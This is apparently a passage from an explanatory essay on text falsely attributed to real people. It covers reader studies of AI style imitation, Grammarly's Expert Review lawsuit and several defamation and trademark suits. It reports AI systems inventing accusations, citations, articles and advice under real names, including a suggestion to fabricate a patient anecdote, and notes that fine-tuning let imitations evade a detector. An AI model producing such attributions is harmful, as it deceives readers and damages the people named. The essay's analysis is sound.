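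Emiliou had proposed that a pastiche must be intended to be recognised as an imitation, but the Court did not require that intention. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU* explains that it is enough if someone who knows the earlier work, and has the necessary understanding, can recognise the pastiche. An honest imitator therefore needn't prove his intent, and claiming to have meant a tribute wouldn't excuse a forger.

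This ruling concerns when someone may reuse copyrighted material, which is a separate question from whether readers know who wrote a text. The fake clipping deceives the residents even if it contains none of Ellwood's sentences and so infringes no copyright in her columns. A collage of her best lines headed "Not by Mara Ellwood" might infringe her copyright if it doesn't qualify as pastiche or parody, although it deceives nobody. An English court kept the two questions apart in 2022, in a case about a dining show based on the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*. According to 8 New Square's *Shazam v Only Fools The Dining Experience [2022] EWHC 1379 (IPEC)*, the court found that the show was a "mere imitation" and neither parody nor pastiche, and found separately that its title was liable to deceive the public.

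The Court of Justice also chose a reader who is a poor test of whether an imitation would mislead people about who wrote it. Someone who has read Ellwood for years might spot an imitation at once, because the jokes are slightly too broad or because she would never praise the mayor, but the person most at risk of being misled knows her only as a name in the local paper.

### How well readers spot an imitation

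Even people who know an author well can fail to recognise a good imitation. In an early test, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

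Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his own answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one particular machine answer more often than his. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. Another 98 people without this background, who only had to tell which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance.

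All the participants knew that four of the five answers were fake. Someone who sees a forged column in a residents' group has no such warning and no genuine text to compare it with, so these scores probably overstate how often people would notice a fake in ordinary life. The model matched Dennett's style better than his opinions, and its answers often contained views he didn't hold. Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that presenting such output as a quotation or even a paraphrase of Dennett would be a form of counterfeiting.

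Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a larger experiment with models from 2024, which are much newer than GPT-3. They had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at imitating 50 award-winning authors, among them Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words and received the same instructions: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage.

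In a second round, the researchers took 30 of the authors and fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each, training it further on that author's complete works. The 28 writers, who never rated their own work, and 516 other people with college degrees then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the real author's passage. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI passage. The percentages for the models given only instructions are converted from the study's odds ratios.

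| How the model learned the style | Judges | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
| Instructions only | Other readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | Other readers | 80% | 70% |

Models given only instructions failed to convince the trained writers but did as well as the human imitators with everyone else. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI imitations. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the models' passages before fine-tuning but only 3% after. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost $81 for the median author.

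The experiment compared imitations with each other, so it doesn't show how many readers would take one for a genuine passage by Atwood. It also tested imitations of literary prose by prolific authors. Judging by its cost, the smallest training set held nearly 900,000 tokens, or roughly 16 years of weekly 800-word columns. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of training text and the quality of the imitation within the range they tested. A local columnist may have written too little for this method, but her newspaper style may be easier to copy than a Nobel laureate's.

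More recent tests agree with these results. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. The quiz measured readers' taste, not whether they could identify the author. The researchers also cite a New Yorker report that accomplished novelists had trouble telling fine-tuned imitations from human writing.

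A user who asks for a parody can't assume that small flaws in the imitation will show readers it is a parody. If the imitation is good and its content is plausible, only its label and the context in which it appears distinguish it from a forgery.

### Three questions for hard cases

The court cases and the experiments suggest three questions to ask about any text that uses a real person's name or voice:

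1. Would an ordinary reader take the words as genuine?
2. Does the label stay with the text when someone copies it?
3. Is the name the subject of the text or its claimed source?

The ordinary reader, in Lightman's sense, sees the heading and the photograph and may skip the small print. An attentive admirer of Ellwood is the wrong test because she is the least likely to be fooled. The question about copying matters because text is often shared without its label, as the video about nuclear war was when it reached WhatsApp without its notice. The question about the name separates text about Ellwood from text presented as hers. A satirical report headed "Mara Ellwood Demands Kettle Licence" may be unfair or even libellous, but it appears under the newsletter's name, so readers know who is responsible for it.

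Applied to the running example and to some close variants, the questions give these answers:

| Text | Taken as genuine? | Does the label survive copying? | Role of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled spoof | No, with its heading | No, if someone crops the heading | Subject |
| The same spoof, rewritten with absurd demands | No | Yes, because the signal is in the sentences | Subject |
| Fake clipping | Yes | It has none | Claimed source |
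| Requested draft | Yes, and rightly | It needs none | True source, once she adopts it |
| Invented citation | Yes | It has none | Claimed source |
| Product advice | Yes | It has none | Claimed source |
| Column in Ellwood's style, signed by its writer | No | Usually, since people tend to copy bylines | Absent |

The clipping, the citation and the app's advice meet none of the criteria, but the draft is acceptable because Ellwood consented. The labelled spoof differs from the clipping only in its heading.

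An assistant can't stop people from cropping out a heading that labels a text as parody, but it can make the spoof easier to recognize without one. It could have Ellwood demand that the council station an inspector beside every kettle, or call the paper the Northport Complainer. It could also leave out the masthead, photograph and date, which add little to the joke but make a forgery much more convincing. A quick check is to delete the first and last lines and see whether a stranger would still know that Ellwood didn't write the rest. Companies' usage policies often make exceptions for parody, and a text that passes this check has a much stronger claim to them than one that relies on a removable label.

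Sometimes the answers conflict. A column on water charges "by Julius Caesar" names a false source, but nobody will believe it and no living person has to answer for it. A short story about Ellwood may contain a speech so realistic that it circulates on its own as something she said, which changes her from a character into the claimed source. The writer could reduce the risk by tying the speech to invented events, so that it makes little sense outside the story.

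Serious pastiche is the hardest case because it has no absurdity to show readers that it is an imitation. A teacher might ask for a column in Ellwood's manner so that a class can study how she builds an argument. The assistant can state the teacher's purpose in the title and leave off the byline, but an imitation accurate enough to teach from will still contain paragraphs that could pass for hers. One remedy is to choose a topic she could not have written about, such as the water supply of ancient Rome. The imitation can then keep her sentence rhythms, and no resident could mistake it for her opinion of the council.

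## Consent: ghostwriting, licensed voices and simulated experts

Ghostwriting is writing that appears under another person's name with that person's consent. An assistant ghostwrites for Mara Ellwood when she reads its draft, agrees with it and files it. This doesn't wrong her, but her readers haven't consented to anything, and they may assume that she did the thinking herself.

Consent can also mean two different things. A person can permit others to put her name on texts they haven't written yet, or she can adopt a particular text by reading it and standing behind it. An executive who tells her press office to put her name on whatever it needs has given permission, so she can't complain when an article appears. Requiring permission protects the person named, but readers depend on adoption, because an executive who has never seen the article's figures can't say whether they are right.

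### Four texts signed with consent

How much adoption is enough depends on what the audience wants from the person named.

| Text | What the audience wants from that person | What an assistant can do without misleading anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | A commitment | Write all of it, if she reads it and means it |
| Executive's opinion article | A judgement drawn from experience | Put her argument into words |
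| Reporter's story | First-hand inquiry | Draft from her notes, if she checks the draft against them |
| Scientist's signed review of a colleague's paper | An independent assessment | Correct the language |

Audiences know that politicians employ speechwriters, and they mostly want to learn what the speaker will do. Replacing the speechwriter with an assistant changes little, except where the speech describes the speaker's own life. If the assistant invents a childhood memory, listeners will believe it happened to her. The assistant can avoid this by leaving a marked gap for her to fill.

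The executive's article is harder to judge. She may have worked out the argument herself and left only the wording to the assistant, or she may have supplied a topic, skimmed the result and found nothing to object to. Readers think the argument came from her thirty years in the water industry, but in the second case she drew on that experience only to approve the text quickly. Skimming is a weaker check than working out the argument, because errors in fluent text are easy to miss. Some survived five rounds of editing in Steven Rosenbaum's book.

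Readers rely on a reporter to have made the calls and seen the documents. She can let an AI assistant write the sentences, much as reporters once phoned in facts for a colleague to write up. But if the assistant adds a quotation that isn't in her notes, her approval can't make it true.

The case for using an assistant is weakest for the scientist's review. A journal editor who requests a review wants that scientist's judgement, and could have given the paper to an assistant herself. If two reviewers each sign a verdict from the same model, she will count two independent opinions when she has only one. This misleads her even if both reviewers agree with every word.

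The same standard applies to human and AI ghostwriting, since a scientist who submits a review secretly written by a student misleads the editor just as one who submits an AI's review does. It is therefore not unfair to AI, even though people have used human ghostwriters for centuries without telling anyone. AI does reduce the effort involved, because an assistant can write a whole article from a one-line request, while a human ghostwriter usually has to interview the client, who must then do some thinking.

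### How Grammarly's "Expert Review" worked

The budgeting app that offered "advice from Mara Ellwood" closely resembles a real product. In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant with about 40 million daily users, launched Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. The feature commented on their writing under the names of well-known authors, journalists and academics. The company, since renamed Superhuman, apparently hadn't asked any of them.

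One of the people named was Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which her lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman signed, describes what customers saw after they uploaded a text. They first saw a message that Grammarly was "finding experts to review your piece", then another, such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a summary of her career. Short comments like "Sharpen the opening" then appeared under her name beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted sample text into the draft.

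Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the names came from popular language models. He was speaking in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, an interview with the site's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, whose name the feature had also used. Mehrotra said the process resembled asking a chatbot who would give the most useful feedback on a text, then having it generate feedback from those people's works. The technology journalist Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, wrote instead that the company had curated a list. If Mehrotra is right, a model picked each name, but the company had already decided to show customers the names of real people. Customers couldn't request a particular expert.

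Much of the advice was bland. Newton submitted a colleague's report about a protest and received a suggestion under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. The suggestion was to open with sensory details, such as "chalk dust in the air".

Other advice was dangerous. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) describes a suggestion made under her name for a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' private information to Facebook. The tool proposed replacing the first sentence with a story about an invented patient called Laura, and offered a button to paste it in. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes Angwin as saying that such a deception could end her career, or that of any journalist who followed the advice.

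Newton and Mehrotra disagree about how visible the disclaimers were. Newton found one a few hundred words down a support page, stating that references to experts did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. Mehrotra said that the panel also carried notices, at the top and bottom, that the experts had no relationship with the company. But in the screenshot that Newton sent to Kara Swisher, her name appeared in blue beside the text with nothing to show that the advice wasn't hers. Even on Mehrotra's account, the design had the same flaw as the spoof diary of Alan Clark, in which a correct notice was less prominent than the name.

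### From opt-out to lawsuit

The feature ran for about seven months before it attracted much attention. Wired covered it on 4 March 2026, and journalists at The Verge then found their own names in it. Superhuman first responded by setting up an email address where experts could ask to be left out.

An opt-out treats silence as consent, which makes sense only if people know there is something to refuse. Superhuman had not told the experts that it was using their names. Angwin, who found out from Newton's column, says there was no public list to check.

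On 11 March the company disabled the feature and apologised, and Angwin sued it in a federal court in New York. Patel suggested that the lawsuit had forced the withdrawal, but Mehrotra denied this. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) supports Mehrotra on the order of events, reporting that the company announced the withdrawal before Angwin sued.

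Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without consent, which she estimates to be at least hundreds of people. She makes four claims:

- misappropriation of identity under California's common law;
- knowing use of people's names to sell a product, under California's Civil Code;
- use of living people's names for trade without written consent, under New York's Civil Rights Law;
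- unjust enrichment, as an alternative to the other three.

Angwin asks for damages, a court order against further violations and the revenue the company earned from using the names. The *Class Action Complaint* lists loss of control, loss of payment and the risk of blame among the harms. A student who followed "Angwin's" advice and got a bad grade might hold it against her. An advertisement that used her photograph without permission would also exploit her name, but it wouldn't make her appear responsible for errors in a student's work.

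Superhuman says the claims are without merit. Mehrotra mainly argues that the feature attributed ideas to their sources and did not impersonate anyone. He also said it was used very little. That would limit how many people it could have misled, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the experts never agreed. Patel pointed out that Angwin is suing over the commercial use of names, a claim that doesn't depend on impersonation. Mehrotra replied that the company had used names only to credit sources, and left the legal arguments to the court.

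*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* is before Judge John G. Koeltl, according to Law360 (2026). By June 2026, Law360 had reported only the filing, with no ruling on whether the feature was lawful.

### What "inspired by" can and can't excuse

Mehrotra is right that authors want credit when others use their work. He argued that nobody could discuss anyone's ideas if every mention of a source counted as a use of its author's identity. But crediting an idea to a source makes sense only if the source contains that idea.

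Suppose that Ellwood has published a guide to writing columns, which advises beginning with an object from the reader's kitchen. An assistant could apply it to a student's draft in either of these ways:

- "Ellwood's guide recommends opening with a household object. Your draft opens with a percentage, so you could start with a kettle."
- "Mara Ellwood says your opening is weak."

The first comment makes a claim about the guide, which the student can look up, and applies it to his draft. If the application is poor, the assistant is at fault. Ellwood doesn't need to approve such a comment any more than she needs to approve a review of her book. The second comment attributes to her a verdict on a draft she has never read. Knowing the guide well doesn't justify that, and the comment is false even if she would agree with the verdict.

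"Inspired by" can describe a comment that draws on an author's work or one that has no basis in it. The explanation beneath the advice from "Carreyrou" cited the vivid detail in his book *Bad Blood*, which readers can check. Under Grammarly's own name, it would have been an ordinary reference. But the tool also used Patel's name to recommend adding emotional words to a headline, and credited his podcast, where he says he has never given such advice. The Verge Today's *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026) adds that the source links were often broken or led to material that didn't mention editing. If the cited work doesn't contain the advice, the citation is invented, even when it is worded as "inspired by."

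The method also has a problem, because published articles show the result of editing but not what the editor changed. A model could process everything Patel has published and still have little evidence of how he edits, and Mehrotra agreed with him about this. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026) quotes a comparison by Stevie Bonifield, who wrote about the feature for The Verge. The tool, using the name of the site's senior editor Sean Hollister, suggested adding background that the draft already contained. The real Hollister has edited Bonifield's work and prefers to avoid repetition.

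John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that the company used scholars' names to make its feedback feel more credible. A simple test is to delete the name and see what the user loses. "Sharpen the opening" is just as useful without Angwin's name, so the name added only authority. But if the assistant deleted the reference to Ellwood's guide, the student would lose a book he could consult.

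Newton notes that anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to edit a draft the way he would, and it will comply without his permission or a disclaimer. He still thinks Grammarly's feature was worse because the company sold this ability as a product, but he considers the difference smaller than he would like. Another difference is that the chatbot's user chose the name and knows that Newton isn't replying. That makes the result closer to pastiche, unless the user forwards it to a colleague as "Casey Newton's comments".

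### People who cannot consent

Expert Review also used the names of dead writers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the feminist author bell hooks. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly's AI is recruiting writers, alive and dead* notes that Sagan, unlike the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, can't say whether he wants to become a chatbot. He also can't use an opt-out address.

Anyone who knows that Sagan died in 1996 will realize, even without a label, that he hasn't read their essay. But the feature also listed little-known academics, and a student may not know whether one of them is alive. Even a reader who knows that an author is dead may believe the advice reflects what that author thought about writing.

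An author's estate (the heirs or executors who manage the author's rights) can solve only part of the problem. Where the law gives it control over the author's name, it can set conditions, collect payment and refuse uses the author would have hated. But legal protection varies. The New York provision that Angwin relies on protects living people, and Schneider (2026) reports in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that the state's latest extension, in December 2025, covers digital replicas of dead performers.

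An estate can't adopt new words for a dead author. If a reader challenges a sentence from a simulated Carl Sagan, his heirs can say what he published, but not whether he would have stood by that sentence. Instructions an author left before dying are better evidence of permission than an heir's guess, but they don't make later output the author's own statements. A guardian likewise can't adopt new words for someone with advanced dementia.

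A simulation of a dead author should be labeled as a simulation, no matter who has licensed it. It is easier to justify when it retrieves the author's own passages and quotes them exactly, because those words are genuine without anyone's new approval.

### What a licence has to settle

Some living experts have agreed to be simulated. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had companies build a talking video double of him, as Popular Science's *Watch a tech billionaire talk to his AI-generated clone* reports. Kaag made a chatbot with the company Rebind by recording 30 hours of commentary on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*. He says that Rebind contracts teachers to provide such commentary and that its software inserts their words into conversations verbatim. He can answer for every sentence because he said it, but the software could still show a remark in reply to the wrong question.

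Another company, GPTZero, offered a looser arrangement to Wes Fenlon, a PC Gamer editor whose name Grammarly had used. It would pay him a single fee of $2,000 to define a few of his editing principles and review sample outputs until they sounded like him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would then generate the comments. Fenlon acknowledged that this at least drew on how he edits, but he still called the product offensive, partly because of the price and partly because he considers the underlying model to be built on stolen writing. A licence from him couldn't resolve the second objection, because the other writers would still not have agreed.

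Superhuman now offers experts who build their own agents a 70/30 revenue split, Mehrotra told The Verge. The Authors Guild argues that unlicensed products take this kind of income away from writers. But even a paid expert can give informed consent only if she knows what the company may generate under her name.

If Ellwood licensed her name for use in a writing tool, the contract would first have to define what the tool may do under that name. She might allow it to comment on the structure of a column but not to give opinions on public issues. Without that limit, a student who submits an essay on water charges could receive "her" view of the council. The contract should also state which products may use her name, whether the company may advertise with it, and whether the simulation may speak as "I".

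Reviewing samples before launch gives limited protection. Suppose Ellwood would reject 5% of the tool's comments, and she checks 50 chosen at random. The chance that she finds none to reject is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If she then approves the tool and it generates 10,000 comments, she would have rejected about 500 of them. Customers' drafts may also differ from the samples, and the company may replace the model. She therefore needs to keep seeing a sample of real outputs, with customers' private details removed, and to review the tool again whenever the model changes.

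She also needs the right to withdraw, because her views may change or the tool may embarrass her. A licence sold for a one-time fee with no end date could then leave her name on advice she no longer believes. Withdrawal should stop new comments quickly, without requiring her to prove fault. It can't remove old ones from customers' documents, so the company should keep dated records that let her check what the tool generated under her name. The contract should also state whether the licence ends at her death.

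None of these terms informs the student, who isn't a party to the contract. The tool could inform him by printing a line beside each comment: "Generated from Mara Ellwood's editing principles. She has not read your draft."

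## What the law says about false attribution

A licence binds only the company that signs it. Mara Ellwood has to rely on general law against a forger or an assistant that invents a quotation. Few legal systems treat false attribution as a wrong in itself, so she would have to bring her complaint under laws that protect reputations, names, trademarks, authorship or personal data. None of these covers all five versions of her column. Most court rulings about AI are also preliminary and decide only whether a case may continue.

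### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation law protects reputation. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge lists what a claimant there must show: the statement is defamatory, it refers to her, someone else received it, that person would understand it as defamatory, and it injured her. For some kinds of accusation, she doesn't have to prove a specific financial loss.

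Lawyers call it "publication" when a statement reaches even one other person, so an answer that a student sees in a private chat counts. If Ellwood asks the question herself and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication.

American law also requires fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ellwood may well count as a public figure in a dispute she writes about. Adams explains that a claimant suing a company must trace this state of mind to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, those people read the article before it ran, but nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so the argument depends on what the staff knew about the model and what complaints they had received.

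English defamation law doesn't generally require proof of fault, but since 2013 claimants have had to show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

Both the user and the AI company may be liable. A user who posts a defamatory forgery counts as publishing it, even if the AI wrote it. In the United States, the company's liability depends partly on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from being held liable for content that other people provide. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, explains why the law doesn't cover AI-generated content. Google's motion to dismiss the Delaware case relied on three other arguments, not on Section 230.

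### The ruling in favour of OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the lawsuit as apparently the first of its kind. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint that had nothing to do with Walters, and ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused him of fraud and embezzlement.

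In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), she first found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact. Walters also failed to show that the journalist had believed it. He argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. Cason found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

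In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman welcomes the result and calls the suit bogus. He reads the ruling as implying that a developer who takes steps against hallucinations (false statements generated by a model) cannot be acting with actual malice. If other courts agreed, public figures would rarely win, because any serious developer takes some steps of this kind. But Cason's first ground depends on the reader having reason to doubt the answer, and a student who pastes an invented Ellwood quotation into his essay has no such reason.

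### Starbuck, Wolf River and two Munich publishers

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products, including claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the products also fabricated sources for their claims, as ChatGPT did when it accused Jonathan Turley. On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit.

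Unlike Walters, Starbuck alleges that he warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. If the letters identified the falsehoods, and staff who could have corrected them did nothing, that would be evidence of actual malice. Adams had not seen the letters, but at this stage she only had to decide whether this could have happened. Google pointed to its disclaimers, but she had no evidence of what they contained or which users saw them.

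Delaware's low threshold also let in weaker material. Starbuck relies on chatbot output stating that the chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Before any evidence had come in, Adams would not rule out that this was true. On The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh called such "admissions" red herrings. He is surely right, since a model that produces false criminal records can also produce false user statistics. He took the alleged failure to act after a warning more seriously.

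Google accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't establish this. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Unlike Turley, the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric has evidence linking a false AI answer to lost sales. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the firm they had cancelled contracts after finding the claim through Google. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* puts the damages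 sought at over $100 million.

In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the suit out of state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judge sent it back to state court without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges answered that the overview was a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* adds that each breach of the court's order could cost Google up to €250,000.

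This was a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal. The legal question also differed from the one in Walters's suit, because German courts can order a company to stop spreading a falsehood without finding the company at fault. Someone who mainly wants a false answer removed may find such an order more useful than a claim for damages.

### Why a harmless quotation usually escapes

These claimants all complained of serious accusations. Ellwood's column only argues that a flat water charge is unfair to pensioners, and nobody will think less of her for it. So she has no defamation claim over the fake clipping or the invented citation, even though both attribute words to her that aren't hers. By contrast, the quotations in *Masson* reached a jury because they made Jeffrey Masson look vain or dishonest.

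Many American states recognise a related claim called false light, which covers false portrayals that are not strictly defamatory. The portrayal must be highly offensive to a reasonable person and reach a wide public, so the claim does not cover a mild opinion or an answer in one student's chat.

The Northport Courier is in much the same position. If an assistant writes a false accusation against a councillor under the paper's name, the councillor is the obvious claimant. To bring its own claim, the paper would have to show that readers now think its journalism is careless or dishonest, which is hard when only a few people saw the article.

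### Names used to sell something

The American right of publicity protects a person's name and likeness against commercial use without consent. It comes from state law and varies by state. A claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone said anything false or that her reputation suffered. The lawsuit over Grammarly's "Expert Review" relies mainly on this right.

The rule clearly applies to the budgeting app, whose maker used Ellwood's name and photograph to sell a product. It doesn't apply to the fake clipping, because the person who posted it wasn't selling anything.

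An invented citation is harder to classify. The AI company charges for its assistant, so Ellwood could argue that every name in an answer helps to sell it. But publishers also profit from news reports and books that name people, and American law generally permits this because the name is part of the information. A court would have to decide whether that freedom extends to false information. Even if it does not, Ellwood would need to show that the company exploited her name, not just that a model happened to generate it.

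### False credit as a trademark problem

A newspaper has no right of publicity, but it has trademarks. The Lanham Act, the main American trademark statute, gives it two claims. In a false-association claim, the owner of a valid mark must show that the defendant used it in commerce without consent in a way likely to confuse consumers about who produced or approved something. Only the owner of a famous mark can bring a dilution claim, which covers uses that weaken or tarnish the mark even if they confuse no one.

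The clearest ruling on invented articles is McMahon (2025), in *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*. Fourteen publishers, including the Guardian and The Atlantic, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere. They alleged that when a user requested a particular article and Cohere's model had no access to outside documents, the model often made up the entire text and presented it under the publisher's name.

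Cohere argued that it had not used the marks in commerce because its customers buy access to the model, not individual answers. McMahon replied that the names appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers. Cohere also objected that the publishers had not found any confused customers. She held that they didn't need to yet, because the marks in Cohere's answers were identical to theirs. She also found confusion plausible because publishers license articles to other AI companies.

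Cohere's remaining defence was nominative fair use, which allows a company to use another's trademark to refer to the trademark owner's product. Cohere said it had named the publishers only to identify what the user wanted. The publishers answered that, by this logic, anyone could use Chanel's name to identify handbags that Chanel hadn't made. McMahon agreed with the publishers and called their complaint "a classic passing-off claim".

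She decided only whether the publishers could proceed, and *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (Weld, 2026) shows that the two sides were still exchanging evidence in June 2026. The facts are also unusually favourable to the publishers, because a full fake article under a real masthead looks much more like a counterfeit product than a one-line citation does.

The New York Times included a trademark dilution claim when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It alleged, among other things, that their models credited it with content it had never published. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed similar claims by four other newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, to go ahead. OpenAI had disputed only whether those papers' marks were famous.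 It had not asked Stein to dismiss the Times's own dilution claim, so he did not rule on it.

Fame is hard to prove. The four newspapers met the requirement, for now, by pointing to more than a century of publication, readers in all 50 states and 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them. In a later case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, accepted that only one of seven marks, Mashable, met it. For the other six, including CNET and IGN, the complaint described popular websites but didn't show that the general public recognised the marks themselves. The Northport Courier would have no chance of meeting this requirement, so dilution law protects the outlets best able to publicise a denial and leaves out local papers.

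Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and the publisher of the New York Post sued Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) describes their claims of false designation of origin and dilution over made-up text that Perplexity credited to their papers. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case or transfer it to California. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) shows that this decision concerned which court should hear the dispute, not whether false credit infringes a trademark. The parties were still arguing over documents in March 2026, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

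Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* reports that Britannica and Merriam-Webster have also sued OpenAI over hallucinations and undisclosed omissions displayed beside their names. In a motion to dismiss a suit by CNN, Perplexity (2026) argued that its answers do not falsely imply an affiliation with the broadcaster and that its use of CNN's marks is nominative fair use. That defence is much stronger when the answer accurately reports what CNN published.

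### The right not to be named as author

British law comes closest to addressing the question directly. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as author. Ellwood would not have to prove that the column damaged her reputation, that anyone made money from it, or that her name is famous. The attribution can be implied, so the right could cover an unsigned imitation posted with a hint that she wrote it. The right lasts until 20 years after her death and doesn't apply if she consented.

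Damages for false attribution can be small. In a case from the early 1970s, brought under an earlier version of the right, the singer Dorothy Squires sued the News of the World over a first-person article published under her name. She had spoken to the reporter, but the words were largely the reporter's. A jury awarded her £4,300 for libel and only £100 for false attribution. Alan Clark later relied on section 84 in his case against the Evening Standard.

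The section clearly applies to the person who posted the clipping. Someone who puts a work online under a false name infringes the right if he knows, or has reason to believe, that the attribution is false, and this person knew because he ordered the forgery.

The rule against false attribution is harder to apply to the AI company. An answer shown to one student may not count as communication to the public, and the company could argue that it had no reason to doubt that particular byline. A single invented sentence may also be too short to count as a literary work. A claim probably would not fail just because a machine wrote the text. The Act excludes computer-generated works from an author's right to be named and right to object to distortion, but not from the rule against false attribution.

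The Courier can't use section 84, because that section protects those falsely named as authors, not newspaper titles. The paper could sue for passing off, but it would have to show that it has goodwill among the public, that the defendant misrepresented something as coming from the paper, and that this caused or was likely to cause damage.

Australia's Copyright Act 1968 also contains a right against false attribution, but gives it to the work's real author, who can object when someone else gets the credit. If a stranger wrote a column and a newspaper printed it under Ellwood's name, the stranger would hold the right. If an assistant wrote it, there may be no author to hold the right. In either case, Ellwood would have to rely on passing off or on Australia's ban on misleading conduct in trade.

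### Why American law has no general equivalent

American copyright law includes a right against false attribution only for visual art. A 1990 statute lets a painter stop others from using her name on paintings she didn't make, but it doesn't give a columnist the same right over columns.

One reason is that American copyright mainly protects economic interests, while many European systems also recognise an author's personal tie to her work. When the United States joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, in 1989, Congress concluded that existing laws on defamation, privacy and unfair competition already gave authors enough protection.

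The First Amendment also limits laws against false attribution. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Six of the nine justices voted against the law and rejected the idea that statements lose all protection just because they are false. Legislators can more easily justify a ban on false bylines that defraud readers or injure the person named than a ban on all false bylines.

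The Lanham Act fills part of the gap. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld an order against calling a film "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", because King had no part in making it. The Supreme Court limited such claims in *Dastar* (2003), and Cohere relied on that ruling. But as McMahon explained, *Dastar* concerned companies that present someone else's content as their own. An assistant that credits its own text to the Guardian does the reverse. So authors like King still have a remedy if the false credit is commercial and likely to mislead buyers.

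### What regulators can do

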